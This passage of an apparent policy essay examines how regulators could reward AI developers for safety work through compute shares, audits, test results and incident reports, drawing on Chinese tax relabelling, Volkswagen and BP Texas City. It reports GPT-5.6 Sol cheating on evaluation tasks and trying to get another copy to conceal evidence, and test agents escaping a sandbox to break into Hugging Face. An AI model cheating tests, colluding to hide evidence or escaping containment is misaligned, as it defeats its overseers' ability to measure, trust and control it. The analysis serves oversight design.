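| 1% or 2% at first, the rest in the last year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

On the last reading, a team that received 1 or 2 percent in its first year was on schedule. An auditor with full access to OpenAI's records could have determined how many chips the team used, but not whether the company had broken its promise.

OpenAI also promised a share only of the computing power it had already secured. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year, 20 percent of the original amount is only 5 percent of the new total. Such growth is realistic for AI. Gan reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

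### Proposals for a fixed share

Other proposals would have every large developer devote a fixed share of its resources to safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below that, although it covers only computing power, which is one part of a research budget.

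Bengio and colleagues proposed no method for measuring the share, and their list of eligible work was broad. It included interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and improving robustness, which is a model's reliability in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledged that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, and customers also want reliable products. A developer could probably get part of the way to a third by relabelling work it was already doing.

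In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies be required to use a minimum share of their total computing power for safety research. The share would start at about 5 percent and could later rise to 25 percent. Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on that computing power, with limited exceptions, so that regulators would not need to separate safety research from capabilities research.

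Publication makes it expensive to relabel capabilities work as safety research. Suppose a developer claims a $40 million reward by relabelling a capabilities project it would have run anyway. If the results stay secret, the claim costs it nothing. But if the results are worth $60 million as a secret and only $15 million once rivals can read them, publishing them costs the developer $45 million, which is more than the reward.

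The AI Futures Project recognises that the rule might lead companies to keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments so as not to reveal it. They would then learn less about their real systems from those experiments. Under the proposal, researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would have to ensure that any progress on capabilities was still made public. Publication would also be unsuitable for some safety work, such as tests that reveal how a model could help someone build a weapon.

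Both proposals include a minimum share but no reward for meeting it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, comes closer. It proposes that the government should give companies incentives to move computing power and talent into safer activities, including safety research, once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk.

In Gan's model, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth. The model assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that computing power has diminishing returns for the other half. The true speedup could be larger or smaller.

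### How Chinese firms relabelled their spending

China's InnoCom programme gives a tax cut to firms that spend enough on research and development. From 2008, qualifying firms paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of the usual 25 percent. To qualify, large firms had to spend at least 3 percent of sales on research and development, medium-sized firms 4 percent and small firms 6 percent.

A firm just below the threshold could cut its tax bill substantially by reporting slightly more research spending. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million yuan would pay 25 million yuan in tax if it reported 29 million yuan of research spending, but about 15 million if it reported 30 million.

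Chen and colleagues examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011 and counted how many reported each level of research spending as a share of sales. Firms bunched at 3, 4 and 6 percent, and each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Without the tax cut, the counts should have fallen smoothly as the share rose. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, began to bunch at 3 percent after losing them.

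The researchers estimated the size of the response by fitting a smooth curve to the firms far from a threshold and comparing it with what firms near the threshold reported. In 2011, large firms near a threshold reported 25 percent more research than the curve predicted, medium-sized firms 17 percent more and small firms 10 percent more.

Bunching showed that firms were responding to the tax cut, but they could have reached the thresholds by doing more research. The evidence of relabelling came from their administrative expenses, where Chinese firms report research alongside managers' salaries, travel and office equipment. These other expenses dropped exactly at the thresholds. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested firms at the thresholds for other size groups,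 and no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures.

The most likely explanation is that firms reclassified ordinary office costs as research. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data would look the same if a firm had really cut its office budget to pay for research, or had begun to record its research more accurately.

Using a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, they estimated that 24.2 percent of all reported research was relabelled. If firms had no reason to relabel without the tax cut, the relabelled share of the increase caused by the tax cut must be larger.

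Firms had to undergo a special audit to qualify, so the auditors seem to have missed a good deal of relabelling. AI developers might find relabelling even easier, because capabilities work is harder to tell from safety work than a business trip is from research.

### Designing a reward for inputs

The Chinese experience is a reason to avoid sharp thresholds. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety, and the government offers $40 million to any developer that spends at least $120 million. The developer can gain $40 million by relabelling $20 million of management costs as safety spending. If the government instead reimbursed a third of all safety spending, the developer would still receive $40 million for reporting $120 million, but only $6.7 million of that would come from the relabelling.

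One advantage of a threshold is that it mostly tempts developers just below it to relabel spending, while a payment on every dollar gives all developers a reason to do so. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a threshold worked better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common, because officials could concentrate their audits on fewer firms. But a regulator could audit every leading AI developer, so a gradual payment is probably the better choice.

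If the reward depends on an increase over an earlier year (the base year), the regulator should fix its definitions before that year begins. Otherwise a developer could report $60 million of safety work in the base year under a narrow definition and $100 million the next year under a broad one, without doing any more of it. The definitions should cover the details that OpenAI left open: the total used to calculate a share, the schedule, and how to count older chips. The regulator could choose a year that has already ended, which developers can no longer manipulate, but Anthropic's one week of rough labels suggests the records may not exist.

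For shared staff and dual-purpose computing, auditors need records made at the time of the work. Engineers could log their hours by project each week, and developers could label each large computing job before running it. Auditors could then compare a random sample of these records with the code the engineers wrote and how the developer used the results. If a "safety" run produced the model that the developer later sold, at least part of its cost should not count as safety spending.

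A regulator with only a handful of developers will never see a spike like the one in the Chinese data, but it can still check whether other expenses fell as safety spending rose. Developers would have to report their whole research budget by category. If safety spending rose by $30 million in the first year of the reward while spending on general model training fell by $30 million, auditors would know which projects to examine first.

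## Paying for outputs: test results, audit findings and incident records

Audited accounts can show that a developer spent $40 million on safety, but not whether the money made its models safer. Output measures track the results of the work, such as test scores, audit findings or incidents. Unlike reimbursing costs, paying for outputs gives developers a reason to find the cheapest way to make a model safer. But luck affects every output, and a developer can often improve its record without making its models safer.

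### Test results

A safety test provides evidence of a developer's effort when that effort changes what the model does. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the model should refuse more of them in a test. The same test doesn't measure how well the developer protects its model weights.

Some of the noise in a test score comes from testing too few requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and the developer raises this to 93 percent. On a test of 100 requests, the improved model would score lower than the old one about one time in five. A test of 10,000 requests would almost always rank the two correctly.

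A longer test doesn't help if the developer trains its model on the questions. The model can learn to refuse those particular requests and still comply when a user words them differently. The regulator can keep the questions secret and replace them after use, but this makes scores harder to compare from one year to the next.

Developers can also choose which results to report. Suppose a careless developer has a 20 percent chance of passing any one of ten unrelated tests. If it takes all ten, it has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one, and it can leave the failures out of its report. It could get a similar advantage by trying many versions of a model on a single test. To prevent this, the regulator would have to name the test and the version of the model in advance, and require developers to submit every result.

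Using outside testers may not solve the problem. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said the review had changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

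The same assessment shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
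|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

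A time horizon measures capability, so a regulator could not use it to judge how much safety work OpenAI had done, but might use it to decide which models need stronger safeguards. If the cut-off were 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. The result of a safety test can also depend on how cheating is scored, so the regulator should settle the scoring before anyone runs the test. The cheating is better evidence about safety than the time horizon is. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

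Volkswagen went further than training towards a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's announcement covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

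The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating them would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads. Test results are similarly weaker evidence when an AI model can recognise the test, whether or not its developers intended this. A regulator can make the test harder to recognise by using realistic tasks, and should test the same version of the model that customers get.

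### Audit findings

An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, or judge whether the plan is adequate. Suppose a plan requires two days of testing for cyberattack skills before each release. The auditor can confirm from computer logs that testing took two days. To decide whether two days was enough, the auditor would need to know how such skills show up and how thoroughly the testers looked for them, and competent auditors might disagree.

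Checking compliance with a plan is therefore more reliable, but the developer can make the check easier to pass by writing an easier plan. For example, a thorough plan might cost $40 million to carry out and a weak one $5 million. If an auditor checks only compliance, a developer that follows either plan might pass 95 percent of the time, so no reward for passing would persuade it to choose the thorough plan. If the auditor instead judged whether the plan was adequate, and passed the thorough plan 80 percent of the time and the weak one 40 percent, a reward of $87.5 million would be enough. This is the $35 million difference in cost divided by the 0.4 difference in the chance of passing.

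California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describes government bodies as verifying both companies' claims about risks and whether their practices work, and says California needs to strengthen its capacity for such assessments. The law does not require developers to hire outside auditors, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the state attached a reward to SB 53 now, it could more easily pay companies for following their safety plans than for having good ones.

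Even a serious investigation may not assess whether a developer's precautions were adequate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate the agents' behaviour. As Mission Local reported, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. They could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. The public learned a good deal about what the agents did, but a regulator could not have used the findings to grade OpenAI's precautions.

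A regulator should also be careful about paying developers for having few audit findings. A thorough auditor usually finds more faults than a superficial one, so developers would prefer superficial auditors, and the auditor's independence would matter even more. Paying developers to correct the faults that auditors find would reduce this problem, because a longer list of faults would no longer lower their payment.

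An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in March 2005. The refinery had set a target of completing 90 percent of its outstanding process safety tasks, which are meant to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery completed 95 percent in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004. The manager in charge said the rate had fallen since 2003, when the company stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

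This suggests that staff responded to the bonus, although the refinery was also under pressure to cut spending, which could have slowed the work anyway. The completion rate also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Texas City habitually treated safety as paperwork. Before the explosion, staff had marked an outdated startup procedure as current and ticked off critical steps that nobody had completed. To find out whether a company has corrected a fault, an auditor has to inspect the equipment, or in AI the model, as well as the form.

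### Incident records

Incidents are closer to what the public cares about than test scores are. The worst ones are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of safety, so companies often count smaller, more frequent ones. This works only if the smaller incidents have the same causes as disasters.

BP judged safety at its Texas City refinery mainly by personal injuries, which usually result from falls and other simple accidents. In July 2004, refinery managers told a senior executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Yet leaks and other accidental releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but BP still increased its bonuses. One vice president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

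On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at a BP refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries, CBS News reported.

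Federal workplace inspectors had relied on the same measure, concentrating on sites with high injury rates and giving less attention to the risk of rare disasters. After the explosion, they found 301 serious violations at the refinery and fined BP $21 million.

Texas City is a single case, and investigators studied it because it exploded, so we can't use it to estimate how often low injury rates are misleading. But AI developers could make the same mistake if, for example, they took a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that their models were unlikely to escape human control.

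The number of incidents on record also depends on what share of them the company notices and what share of those it reports. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, notices nine and reports all nine. Another has 40, notices 20 and reports four. A reward for the shortest record would go to the second developer, which could shorten its record further, without lying, by monitoring its models less.

Texas City's records had gaps of this kind. The equipment that released the liquid in the disaster had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three appeared in no BP database, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge, and the operators had not reported it. A refinery business plan issued days before the explosion warned that staff were leaving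 some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences.

METR has drawn a similar conclusion about AI. OpenAI shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this behaviour. It might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A government that rewarded developers for few detected cases of misbehaviour would give them a reason to train models this way.

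### Rewarding the report

A regulator can encourage honesty by treating developers better when they report their own incidents than when it catches them hiding incidents. Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much better this treatment should be in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (working paper 1991, journal version 1994).

In their model, a regulator examines people with probability p, and anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act pays a penalty s. Someone who commits the act and stays silent therefore expects to pay ps. If the regulator lets people who confess pay a fixed amount equal to ps, or slightly less, they will confess, because silence costs at least as much. The act still costs them about the same, so they have no more reason to commit it. The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to examine anyone who confesses.

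The same reasoning applies to a reward that a developer can lose. Suppose a developer receives $50 million a year for good safety practice, and auditors have a 20 percent chance of discovering an incident that it hides. If they find one, it loses the whole reward, so hiding an incident costs it an average of $10 million. The regulator could treat a reported incident in several ways:

| Loss for a reported incident | Average loss for a hidden incident | What the developer gains from |
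|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | hiding incidents |
| $9 million | $10 million | reporting incidents and preventing them |
| nothing | $10 million | reporting incidents, but not preventing them |

If the developer loses $9 million for each incident it reports, it is still better off reporting, and each incident it prevents saves it $9 million. If reporting cost nothing, the reward would no longer give it a reason to prevent incidents, though it might have other reasons. Paying for each report would be worse, because developers would earn more by having more incidents.

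The example applies only when the developer has noticed the incident. The regulator could give developers a reason to look for incidents by withdrawing the reward whenever auditors find an unreported one, whether or not the developer knew about it. This rule would sometimes punish a developer that had looked carefully, so it would need an exception for incidents that good monitoring would have missed.

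In *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, Malik (1993) studied pollution that depends partly on chance. Such pollution resembles AI incidents more closely than deliberate offences do. He found that requiring self-reports lets a regulator audit less often but forces it to impose penalties more often. Reporting may therefore save nothing if penalties are expensive to impose, for instance because companies challenge them in court. Reducing a reward before paying it might be cheaper than collecting a fine, though a developer could still dispute the decision.

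Companies may also report small problems and hide large ones. The EPA's Audit Policy lowers fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, more likely to concern reporting rules and less likely to concern emissions. A regulator that judged such a policy by the number of reports would overestimate its success.

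Kaplow and Shavell offer a partial answer in a version of their model with several kinds of harmful act. People who report a minor act still face a chance of examination, and if they have lied they pay the maximum penalty. Let r be the penalty for the act someone reports, R the penalty for reporting the most serious act, and S the maximum. The regulator must examine that person with probability

(R − r) ÷ (S − r).

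Suppose reporting a serious incident costs a developer $10 million, reporting a minor one costs $1 million, and the maximum loss is $50 million. To check honesty, the regulator should examine 20 percent of developers that report nothing, about 18 percent of those that report only a minor incident, and none of those that report a serious one. A developer that wants to hide a serious incident would then gain nothing by reporting a minor one instead.

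These results assume that examinations always reveal the truth and that the regulator can set penalties precisely. Real audits will miss incidents, and the law may fix the penalties. Reports can still be useful even then. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) presents a model in which regulators cannot induce everyone to tell the truth, but can bring behaviour closer to the ideal by punishing the lies they detect.

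### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Failure to report can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review, but the law offers no reward for reporting. If the state had a 20 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected penalty for hiding it would be at most $200,000. A company that expected a report to cost it $5 million in investigations and lost business would save money by staying silent.

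Adding the $50 million reward would change this. With both the reward and the penalty at stake, hiding an incident would cost the company an average of $10.2 million, not counting the bad publicity if it were caught. It would report the incident as long as doing so reduced its reward by less than $5.2 million.

The law also covers few incidents. They include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and deception by a model that subverts the developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reported that a state official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running at the time. KQED also pointed out that other developers may have had similar incidents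 without disclosing them. A developer could therefore have no incidents on record with the state even after its models had broken into another company.

A reward could cover more than the law does, including near misses and escapes during testing. It would also need more detailed reports. The law requires the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text as published by Counsel Stack. Officials might not be able to tell from this information whether the developer could have prevented the incident.

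Developers file reports confidentially, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, which the state must begin publishing by January 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that this falls short of full public visibility. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report, because they have less to fear from customers and competitors. But outsiders who know of an incident can't check whether the developer reported it, so the state would have to do more of the auditing itself.

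## Choosing between inputs and outputs, or combining them

A regulator that pays for inputs has to decide which safety work is worth doing. If it pays for outputs, it can leave that decision to the developer, but luck will affect what the developer earns. Economists have studied this choice for decades, and field experiments have tested both kinds of payment, though with doctors and schoolchildren rather than AI developers.

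### Who knows what works

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, watches what the manager does and pays him a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it has little idea what a good manager would do, so it lets the manager decide. It ties his pay to the project's profit because it has no other good way to stop him from misusing that freedom.

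In Prendergast's model, an agent can work on one of several tasks and knows how valuable each would be. The principal knows only how valuable each task is on average and how much its value varies. If the principal pays for inputs, it can check how hard the agent works, but it has to choose the task itself, because the agent would otherwise choose the one it enjoys most. If the principal pays for outputs, the agent will choose the most valuable task, but output costs more to measure.

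Suppose there are two tasks that look equally good in advance, and their values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. On average, the better one is worth σ/√π (about 0.56σ) more than one the principal picks blindly. If the agent's personal preferences are too small to matter, outputs are the better basis when

σ/√π > m_y − m_e,

where m_y is the cost of measuring output and m_e is the cost of monitoring effort.

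For example, a regulator might spend $20 million more to measure outputs than to monitor inputs. If the values of two possible safety projects have a standard deviation of $20 million, the developer's knowledge is worth only $11 million, and the regulator should pay for inputs. If the standard deviation is $50 million, that knowledge is worth $28 million, and the regulator should pay for outputs. Having more projects to choose from also favours outputs. With a standard deviation of $30 million, the developer's knowledge is worth $17 million if there are two projects and $25 million if there are three.

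An AI developer's favourite task will often be one that improves its products. If a regulator reimbursed everything on a broad list of safety tasks, developers would probably choose training on human preferences rather than less profitable work. When uncertainty is moderate, Prendergast's model suggests a compromise of paying for inputs but letting the agent choose only from a shortlist that excludes the least promising tasks.

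The standard theory predicts less output pay where results are more uncertain, because people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Prendergast wanted to explain why the evidence often doesn't match this prediction. Of 11 studies of executives, three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. Three studies of sharecroppers, and three of five on franchising, found more output pay in riskier settings. These results fit Prendergast's explanation but don't prove it, because researchers rarely observe how much freedom workers have.

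His result also depends on having a reliable measure of output. A surgeon whose pay depends on patients' death rates may avoid risky cases. Other surgeons would probably notice this with appendectomies, but experimental surgery has fewer standard guidelines. If outputs are easier to distort when the work is more uncertain, the result can reverse, making inputs the better basis for rewarding the most uncertain work. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where the work regulators understand least often has the least reliable tests.

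The choice also depends on who keeps the gains. *Input versus Output Monitoring* (Khalil and Lawarree, 1995) finds that a principal should monitor inputs if it is the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever is left after paying the other, and outputs if the agent is. This suggests paying for inputs when the work helps prevent an AI catastrophe, since the public would get most of the benefit, and for outputs when it makes a model reliable for customers, since the developer keeps more of that benefit. The analogy is loose, however, because a government doesn't collect the value of an avoided catastrophe as income.

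### Paying for both

Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, studied an agent that knows more than the principal about the consequences of its actions. Input-based pay exposes the agent to the least risk, but only output-based pay encourages it to use its knowledge well. Raith found that using both is generally best.

The $40 million safety programme illustrates why. Suppose the developer can spend the money on either an effective version or a weak one. The effective version gives it a 90 percent chance of passing the safety review. The weak version gives it a 60 percent chance, no higher than if it did nothing, but improves its products and earns it an extra $9 million. Auditors can confirm that the developer spent $40 million but can't tell which version it chose.

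| Payment | Developer's choice | Government's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million for the audited spending | weak version | $40 million |
| $133 million for passing the review | effective version | $120 million |
| $40 million for the spending and $30 million for passing | effective version | $67 million |

When the government pays for both, the reimbursement covers the cost of the work, so the bonus only has to outweigh the extra $9 million from the weak version. A bonus of $30 million ($9 million ÷ 0.3) is enough. The saving would be smaller if the developer could relabel other spending as safety work.

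### Maternity care in India

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of payment on private maternity-care providers in rural Karnataka, India, between 2012 and 2014. Providers were randomly assigned to contracts, and the final sample had 38 providers with input contracts, 53 with output contracts and 44 with no performance pay. All three groups received the same medical guidelines. Either incentive contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist doctor's salary.

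The input contract paid providers for following the guidelines. For instance, they earned 750 rupees for each percentage point of the recommended childbirth care they provided above 65 percent. The output contract paid for low rates of haemorrhage (heavy bleeding) after birth, pre-eclampsia (a blood pressure disorder of pregnancy), sepsis and newborn death. Providers earned 850 rupees for each percentage point their haemorrhage rate was below 35 percent.

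To measure performance, the researchers interviewed 2,895 new mothers instead of relying on the providers' own reports. They didn't tell providers which questions would determine their pay, and any provider who sent risky patients elsewhere would lose the contract.

The two contracts worked about equally well against haemorrhage, which affected 36.5 percent of mothers in the comparison group. The input contract reduced the rate by 8.4 percentage points and the output contract by 7.4 points, and the gap between these reductions could easily be due to chance. Neither contract clearly improved the other health outcomes.

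Providers earned an average of 13,850 rupees ($252) under the input contract and 56,812 rupees ($1,033) under the output contract. Mohanan and colleagues warn that paying for outputs doesn't necessarily cost more, because a less generous output contract might have achieved the same results.

Part of the extra cost probably came from payments that providers earned by luck. The output contract paid providers 15,000 rupees if none of their newborn patients died. Karnataka had 25 newborn deaths per 1,000 births, and the researchers interviewed about 21 mothers per provider. At that rate, a provider with 21 births would have a 59 percent chance of earning the payment without changing anything. This is the same problem as a false pass in a safety review.

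Skill seemed to matter more under the output contract. Nearly 60 percent of the providers had advanced qualifications in obstetrics or a related field. Under the output contract, their patients had haemorrhage rates 9 percentage points lower than the patients of less qualified providers, while under the input contract the difference was not significant. The output contract also made the better-qualified providers about 36 percentage points more likely to report trying new strategies. In the published version, however, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) concluded only that these providers "may have performed better" under output contracts.

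Providers with output contracts also gave mothers less advice about newborn care, even though the contract rewarded newborn survival. Many believed newborn deaths depended on what families did at home, so they may have put their effort into preventing haemorrhage instead. Mohanan and colleagues found no such decline under the input contract, which paid for the advice itself.

### Paying schoolchildren

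The economist Roland Fryer tested financial rewards on people with far less expertise. Second-graders in Dallas earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short test on it, according to Nevada Policy's *Student Incentives* (2024). In Washington, DC, middle-school pupils could earn up to $10 a day for attendance, good behaviour and other measures such as completing homework. The Institute of Education Sciences (2010), the research arm of the US Department of Education, described both as input experiments. The experiments in New York and Chicago rewarded outputs. Fourth-graders in New York could earn up to $250 a year, and seventh-graders up to $500, for their results on ten exams, while pupils in Chicago earned money for their grades.

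In *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2010) reported that rewards for inputs raised achievement but rewards for outputs did not. In slides from the same month, he estimated that well-designed rewards were worth 2.2 to 3.1 months of extra schooling, at a cost of $14 per pupil in Dallas and $533 in Washington.

The journal article supports a weaker conclusion. Fryer (2011) found no statistically significant overall effect on state test scores in Dallas, New York or Chicago. The only significant effect was among English-speaking pupils in Dallas. The experiments were too small to rule out effects that would have justified the cost.

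Each city paid pupils for either inputs or outputs, so differences in results between cities could also reflect the pupils' ages, their schools or how much they earned. Mohanan and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning input and output contracts within one group of providers.

If rewards for inputs did work better, this may be because children know how to read a book but not how to raise a test score. Fryer noted that the results also fit other explanations, including a lack of self-control and the unpredictability of outputs.

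### What carries over to AI

AI developers are more like the qualified obstetricians than the schoolchildren, because they know their own systems better than any regulator does. This is a reason to pay for outputs when developers know how to produce the result, for example by training a model to refuse to help with weapons. But perhaps nobody knows how to ensure that a much more capable model won't deceive its supervisors. If so, even an expert developer might be like a child who wants a higher test score but doesn't know how to get one.

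AI developers can also influence their results more than the Indian providers could, for example by training a model on the test questions. They would have more to gain, since a reward for AI safety might be worth tens of millions of dollars, while a provider could earn at most $2,700.

The Indian output contract worked partly because haemorrhage is common, so even 21 patients provided some evidence about a provider's care. AI disasters are far too rare to provide such evidence, so a regulator would have to pay for more common results, which may not reflect the risk of a disaster.

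Because there are only a few leading developers, a regulator can't learn much by randomly assigning contracts among them, but it can monitor them more closely than it could a hundred clinics, which makes inputs easier to check. Large developers can also withstand a year of bad luck more easily than a rural clinic can, so they should need less compensation for the risk of being paid for outputs.

### Matching the payment to the work

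Whether it is better to reward inputs or outputs depends on the kind of safety work. There don't seem to be any trials of either approach with AI developers, so the choices in the table are based on theory and analogies with other fields.

Security for model weights resembles the construction project in Canada. Computer security experts already know many useful precautions, such as limiting who can copy the files and recording every attempt to copy them. A year without a known theft is weak evidence of good security, so the regulator could pay mainly for the precautions and hire outside experts to try to break in.

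Rewards for dangerous-capability testing need more careful design, because a developer should not earn more for finding less danger. The regulator can pay for skilled testers, enough time and access to a version of the model without safeguards. It can also offer a bonus that the developer loses if outside testers soon find a dangerous capability that its own team missed.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is closer to the project in Armenia. The regulator doesn't know which projects will work, so it would like to pay for results, but the available benchmarks often measure general capabilities rather than alignment. Prendergast's result is most likely to reverse here. It is probably safer to pay for inputs and let developers choose from a broad shortlist of projects.

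The regulator can observe incident response directly by staging an incident without warning and measuring how long the developer takes to detect and contain it. A developer may know better than the regulator how to organise its staff and tools for this, so outputs are a better basis for rewards than inputs. The regulator should vary the drills so that developers can't prepare for just one kind of incident.

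| Safety work | Does the regulator know which inputs work? | Can it see an output within a year? | Better basis | Likely safety-washing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Mostly | Yes, from attempted break-ins, but rarely from real thefts | Mainly inputs | Counting ordinary IT spending; keeping weak systems out of the break-in test |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Partly | Often, if outsiders repeat the tests | Inputs, with a bonus if outsiders find nothing the developer missed | Long but half-hearted testing; testing only the version with safeguards |
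| Alignment research | Rarely | Seldom | Inputs, with a choice of projects | Relabelling capabilities work |
| Incident response | Partly | Yes, from surprise drills | Mainly outputs | Rehearsing for the drill; neglecting incidents that drills don't cover |

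## Setting the size of the reward when only part of safety is measured

Any measure a regulator rewards will capture only part of what makes a model safe. The reward has to be large enough to persuade a developer to do the measured work, but a large reward can also draw staff and computing power away from safety work that nobody measures. Because of this multitask problem, a small reward, or none at all, is sometimes better than a large one.

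### Two tasks and one reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

An AI developer might face a similar choice between training a model to refuse harmful requests, which a regulator can test, and looking for signs that the model deceives its supervisors, which the regulator can't measure. Let e1 be the developer's effort on refusals and e2 its effort on deception. The two together cost it

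½(e1² + e2²) + γe1e2.

The number γ measures how much working on one task raises the cost of the other. It is high if the same engineers do both and close to zero if the tasks use separate staff and equipment.

The developer has some motive of its own for each task, such as its reputation, worth m per unit of effort. The government also pays α per unit of e1. The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

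e1 + γe2 = α + m

e2 + γe1 = m.

Solving these equations gives

e1 = m/(1 + γ) + α/(1 − γ²)

e2 = m/(1 + γ) − γα/(1 − γ²).

A higher reward therefore increases measured work. If γ is above zero, it also reduces unmeasured work until none is left. Suppose γ is 0.5, m is 1, and a unit of effort on refusals is worth 1 to society, while a unit of effort on deception is worth 3.

| Reward per unit (α) | Measured work (e1) | Unmeasured work (e2) | Total safety value |
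|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a reward of 1, the regulator would see three times as much measured work as before, but the total value of the developer's safety work would be a quarter lower.

Each unit of work the reward adds to measured work (e1) removes γ units from unmeasured work (e2). The reward therefore helps only if a unit of measured work is worth more than γ times a unit of unmeasured work. In the example, 1 is less than 0.5 × 3, so any reward between 0 and 1 lowers the total value. If γ were 0.2, 1 would be more than 0.2 × 3, and a reward of 1 would raise the total value from 3.33 to 3.75.

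If we also count the developer's costs, the best reward is the value of measured work minus γ times the value of unmeasured work. With γ at 0.5, this is −0.5, so the government would ideally charge the developer for training its model to refuse. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general version of this formula. They also point out that an agent who can lower its measured performance at no cost will do so to avoid the charge, so the best reward may be zero.

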